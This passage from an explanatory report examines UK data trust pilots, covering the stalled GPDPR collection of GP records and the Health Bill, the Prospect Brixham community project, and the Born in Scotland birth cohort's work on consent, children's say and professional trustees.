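The literacy problem could also be an argument for trustees. If patients need a national campaign before they can use the portal sensibly, many might be better served by a trustee who studies the requests and decides for them within limits they have set. Delacroix and Lawrence proposed data trusts partly because people lack the time and knowledge to manage their data alone, and a portal by itself leaves them much of that work.

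The Data Trusts Initiative did not pay for the portal. Bowden and colleagues thank it for funding the first stage and the Omidyar Group, a collection of philanthropic organisations, for funding the second. The second-stage money may have come through the Data Empowerment Fund, whose backers, according to fundsforNGOs, included Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. But Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund* does not list the GP project among the eight winners of the fund's open competition, so any money from the fund must have been awarded outside that competition.

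### GP records in 2026

GPDPR never restarted. According to NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme*, NHS England promised to begin only when the doctors' organisations and the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on confidentiality, were satisfied, and when people who opted out late could have their data deleted. It also wanted a secure system in which researchers could work on the records without taking copies away. HSJ's *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles* includes a report of a 75% cut to the programme's budget midway through a financial year.

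In a review for the government in late 2024, Cathie Sudlow treated central access to GP data as England's most urgent data problem. Pulse's *Sharing of GP data is of ‘highest priority’, says Government-commissioned review* reports that she wanted a national GP dataset by early 2026. Instead, on 30 October 2025, NHS England withdrew GPDPR's technical standard, which set out how GP software should prepare and send the records. NHS England's *Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard* (2025) gives no reason. The programme's main web page still described the collection as under development in February 2026, but GPDPR will almost certainly not go ahead in its original form.

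NHS England has since created a narrower way for researchers to get GP data. It has collected this data for research on COVID-19 since the pandemic. Under legal directions issued in 2026, it can also supply the data to other approved studies whose participants have consented, according to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*. This meets one of the patients' main demands, because people agree to a particular study. But it does not give them a trustee, and GP practices must supply the data.

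The government's Health Bill of May 2026 would create a single patient record that combines GP, hospital, mental health and social care information. The bill was still not law at the start of December, when PoliticsHome published *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026). Ali (2026), a trainee GP, warns in the essay *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the bill would shift control of records from clinicians to politicians.

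Many people may not mind national control of patient records. Understanding Patient Data, which studies public attitudes to health data, commissioned a survey of 1,004 people in England. Asked to choose, 61% preferred a nationally controlled record to one managed by GP surgeries, even though respondents trusted GPs most to make decisions about patient data. The question did not include an independent trust as an option.

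At present, a GP data trust would need the cooperation of each practice whose patients had joined, and Tazare and colleagues' data covered 6,587 practices. With a national controller, the trust could negotiate a single agreement, but the trustees would have nobody else to ask if that controller refused.

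## Brixham and Born in Scotland: two pilots built around existing groups

The Brixham pilot began with the town's residents, and Born in Scotland began with the families in a medical study. Because these groups already existed, the organisers knew from the start whom to talk to, whereas the Manchester team had to advertise for patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records. But neither the residents nor the families had come together to bargain over data.

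Case studies like these are mainly useful for finding out which obstacles arise first. They can't show whether a trust changes how organisations use data, because that would require a working trust and, ideally, a similar town or study without one for comparison.

| | Brixham | Born in Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Residents of the town | Pregnant women, their children and some fathers |
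| Which rights | Personal data rights in general | Participants' data rights, mainly over health records |
| Who would be trustee | Nobody named | Independent trustees, possibly experts; nobody named |
| Main work | Events, workshops and articles about local data | Focus groups, legal research, an animation and an infographic |
| What exists in 2026 | A community interest company | The medical study, without a trust |

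### Brixham: a town and its data

The architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick wanted residents to decide together how to use local data. Possible subjects included health, the environment, net zero and "placemaking" (improving a place with the people who live there). Nicholson told Gardner she hoped to lay the foundation for "a new data ecosystem in Brixham".

The team called the project Prospect Brixham and welcomed residents to its website on 1 May 2022. In *Our Data Our Place* (2022), the team promised a year-long pilot "to establish a community data trust", with events, workshops and a data challenge competition. It also published short articles about local life, including one on the cost of heating as winter approached and another on population density in Torbay, the council area that includes Brixham, where about 16 people live on each football-pitch-sized piece of land.

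Articles like these may interest people in data, but people can look up population density without a trust. A trust becomes useful when the data is hard to get without the residents' help. For example, 500 households could ask a trustee to request their energy records from their suppliers. The trustee could then work out which streets spend most on heating and take the figures to the council. Prospect Brixham wanted residents to know their rights over personal data, but it does not seem to have tried such a joint request.

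It is also hard for a trustee to act for a town. Residents' data is spread among energy suppliers, GP practices, shops and the council, and the trustee would have to negotiate with each. Residents may want opposite things. A shopkeeper might use traffic data to argue for more parking, while her neighbour uses it to argue for fewer cars. The trustee could act only for the residents who joined, who might be a small part of the town. A charity could serve the whole town, but its trustees would owe their duty to a public purpose, as in the charity proposed for GP records.

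In an October 2022 post on the initiative's blog about its lessons from the pilot, the team described the data trust as a new form of civic institution that arises from exploring a community's data. If that exploration has to come first, a pilot with less than ten months to spend its grant was unlikely to get as far as appointing trustees.

The team did set up a legal body, Prospect Brixham, which became a community interest company on 22 July 2022, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC (14250019)*. Such a company must work for the benefit of a community, and this one has no shareholders. But its directors owe their duties to the company, so residents do not have the direct claim on them that beneficiaries have on a trustee. The company may have been meant only to run the project until a trust could take over.

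There is no public record that anyone became a data trustee in Brixham or that residents pooled any data or rights, so the trust was probably never created.

Prospect Brixham has continued the storytelling part of its work. In 2026 it is a partner in a project that helps communities in Plymouth and Hastings turn data into stories about their neighbourhoods, according to the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us*. The project combines publicly available data with what residents feel and notice about where they live, and tries to get local decision-makers to listen. The University of Plymouth leads it with money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, and academics from Cambridge are also involved. Residents have a say in how the project collects and interprets data, but it has no trustee and does not pool rights.

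### Born in Scotland: consent given once

Born in Scotland is the trial run for a study that would follow 100,000 pregnant women and their children, according to *Born in Scotland in the 2020s*, the public funder UKRI's record of the grant. A study that follows people born at about the same time is called a birth cohort. The researchers collect medical histories, scans and blood left over from routine tests, and plan to link these with later records from GPs, hospitals and schools.

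Jessica Bell, a legal scholar at Warwick, leads the data trust project. She works with Rebecca Reynolds, who runs the cohort at Edinburgh, and Ann Hagell of the Association for Young People's Health, a charity. Bell and Melissa Wake of Generation Victoria, an Australian birth cohort, had already studied data trusts for long-running health research in one of the initiative's seven research projects.

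Studies like this usually rely on broad consent. According to the University of Warwick's *About the Project*, participants typically agree once, at the start, and may withdraw later. This arrangement is simple, but a woman who signs a form during pregnancy can't know what researchers will want to do with her child's records in 20 years. They may want to add data from a smartwatch, or work with a company that does not exist yet. If she dislikes the new use, often all she can do is leave the study.

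Researchers may not know what participants would accept. The University of Warwick suggests in its infographic about the project that trustees could decide about new or unexpected uses on participants' behalf. It says the team does not yet know how this might work in health research or what legal framework it would need.

Another solution would be to ask participants again each time, but many would not reply. Children of the 90s, a study around Bristol, recruited 14,541 pregnant women. By the time the children were 18, about 8,000 families had completed at least three-quarters of the assessments, according to DARE UK's *Who Owns Data?* (2026). Agreeing to a new use takes less effort than a medical assessment, but a study that waited for everyone's answer would still lose many participants.

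Children of the 90s is also evidence against the need for a trust. The study has produced more than 3,000 scientific papers. Its researchers linked participants' records after interviewing and involving them, and kept the data in a secure research environment. A data trust would have to offer participants more than these safeguards, most obviously a person with the power to refuse the researchers.

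Some participants may want more than that. *A one-size-fits-all approach to data-sharing will not suffice* reports interviews with 25 members of a New Zealand birth cohort, then in their late forties. They trusted the study's researchers but worried about losing control once others had the data. They suggested that the study might have to refuse a request if even one member objected. The study's director led the interviews, which may have made people more willing to express trust in the team.

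Giving each of the 100,000 women a veto would be unworkable. Trustees would have to approve some uses that a minority opposed, and the objectors could then withdraw their data if the trust's terms allowed it.

Recruitment is a further difficulty for a bottom-up trust. By mid-2024, over 800 pregnant participants had chosen to join the cohort. That June it began a trial in the NHS Lothian area that automatically enrolled newly pregnant people unless they opted out, according to the University of Edinburgh's website. They still had to give separate consent for DNA analysis. Automatic enrolment should make the sample more complete, and it strengthens the case for an independent trustee, since many participants will have thought little about the study. But people enrolled this way have not agreed to pool their rights in a trust, so a bottom-up trust would have to approach each of them separately.

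### Children who grow up in the study

Children cannot consent to a study that begins before they are born, so their parents decide for them. Some of those decisions are hard to undo. If researchers have published findings based on a child's DNA, or on records linking her school results to her mother's illness, withdrawing at 18 will not remove those findings from the published work.

A parent's interests may also differ from the child's. A mother might welcome research into how her depression affected her son's schooling, while the son might prefer that nobody had studied it. Under trust law, trustees have long managed property for children too young to do it themselves. A data trustee could likewise owe a duty directly to the child, whatever the parents had agreed to. That would still leave the harder question of when and how the trustee should start listening to the child.

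Children of the 90s went back to its participants about consent when they grew up. DARE UK puts "consented" in quotation marks, which suggests that not everybody gave a clear yes. Waiting until adulthood also leaves a 15-year-old with no more say than a baby. People who work on youth participation use the idea of "evolving capacity", under which children take a larger share in decisions as they become able to. In a trust, a ten-year-old might hear what the study has found, a 14-year-old might join an advisory group, and an 18-year-old could vote for trustees or leave.

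The Association for Young People's Health has run several focus groups with young people from varied backgrounds for Bell's project. These were a sensible substitute for consulting the study's own children, who were babies or not yet born, but those children may have different views when they are old enough to give them.

### Focus groups without published results

The first grant also paid for a three-minute animation and an infographic about data trusts. On 31 May 2023 Warwick hosted a symposium at which members of all three pilots discussed what they had learned. The Australian cohort attended. A joint application followed, and according to UKRI it won $75,000 for 2024 from the Data Empowerment Fund. Like the GP project, Born in Scotland is not on Omidyar Network's list of the fund's competition winners.

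The next step was a focus group of up to 15 women from the cohort. The University of Edinburgh's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025), dated 14 February, describes a meeting of one to two hours, with toys and childcare in the room. Participants would watch the animation and then discuss what they wanted a data trust to achieve and whether they would trust one with their health data.

Everyone invited had already joined a medical study and agreed to hear about other studies, so they probably trusted researchers more than most people do. They also needed enough English to follow the discussion.

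The invitation may have given them a misleading idea of a trustee. It compares the trustee to someone who manages land according to the owner's wishes, whereas the infographic says the trustee will have a legal duty to act in participants' best interests. Wishes and interests can conflict. If a participant wanted to give her data to a company with poor security, for example, a trustee protecting her interests might refuse. A participant who says she would trust a data trust could have either kind of trustee in mind.

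The comparison with Generation Victoria could be informative because the Australian study is far larger and recruits differently. It was open to every child born in the state of Victoria between October 2021 and October 2023, and has enrolled over 117,000 babies and parents, according to Wake, Goldfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Generation Victoria (GenV)*. Parents give written consent for themselves and their child, which covers health, education and social care records and leftover samples. A working group of researchers, ethicists and lawyers advises on ethics, according to the study's protocol, *Generation Victoria (GenV)*. If participants in Victoria and Scotland wanted the same things from a trustee, the finding would be less likely to depend on one country's health service or one way of recruiting.

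Bell planned to present findings at a conference on bioethics and health law in December 2025, but the organisers' programme marks the talk as cancelled. *Data Trusts for Health Research* (Bell, 2025) lists four themes: what participants in the two countries want, how to make trusteeship a profession, how to involve children and young people, and what new data a trust might help researchers collect and link. The abstract does not give the findings.

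The team has published no results from its focus groups. In July 2026 the project's list of outputs, University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* (2023), still included only a blog, the animation and the infographic. There is also no sign that the trust has trustees or holds anyone's rights. In preparation, the researchers had discussed a data trust dashboard with a healthcare app company and asked about training for future trustees.

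### Taking part, and leaving it to professionals

In July 2022 the initiative held a workshop for its pilots on how to give people a lasting part in running a trust. Simon Burall of Involve, a public participation charity, led the workshop, according to Connected by Data, an initiative partner that campaigns for communities to have a say over data. Tim Davies of Connected by Data attended and wrote a follow-up for the initiative's blog.

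Davies argued that a trust's legal form does not by itself keep it in line with its members' interests. In Connected by Data's *Participation pathways* (2022), he described several practical difficulties. A trust must choose between letting members vote on proposals and leaving decisions to a board that includes some of them. The questions are often technical. Members who volunteer may not be typical of the membership, and after some years on a committee they may come to think like the staff.

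His remedy is to let members start with small tasks and move on to larger ones. In his imagined example, the staff of a cooperative that pools data on energy use learn from a survey that members on low incomes are worried about how others will use their data, so they pay a few of these members to come and discuss it. One takes a training course, joins a working group and is later elected to the board. Without the payment, the board would tend to fill up with people who can afford to work for nothing.

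In a second example, a member objects to sharing data with a firm linked to a fossil fuel company. The cooperative's principles allow the deal, but staff help the member campaign against it. The campaign does not succeed at first, but Davies values the skills the campaigners gain. A member whose data goes to the firm anyway may be less satisfied, and would probably care more about a right to withdraw that data.

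Experience with biobanks, which store samples for research, supports Davies's concern with the long run. In *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* (2021), Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods distinguished between involving people early and giving them a continuing role, and found that both need careful design. The continuing role is especially important in a birth cohort, because the children cannot take part at the beginning.

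Delacroix puts more weight on expert help. At a Cambridge event reported by the Centre for Science and Policy, she called for a new profession of intermediaries to negotiate on people's behalf. Her view and Davies's are compatible if a few members supervise the professionals and the others can ignore the details. But those supervisors must be reasonably typical of the other members, which Davies thinks is hard to achieve.

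A profession would also need training, standards, a way to remove bad trustees, and an income. If Born in Scotland reached its target and each of the 100,000 women paid £1 a year, the trust would have £100,000 a year, perhaps enough for one experienced trustee and an assistant. The 800 recruited by 2024 would bring in £800. Few people would want to pay to protect data they had given to medical research, so the money would more likely come from the university or the study's funders. The trustee's salary would then come from organisations whose requests she might have to refuse.
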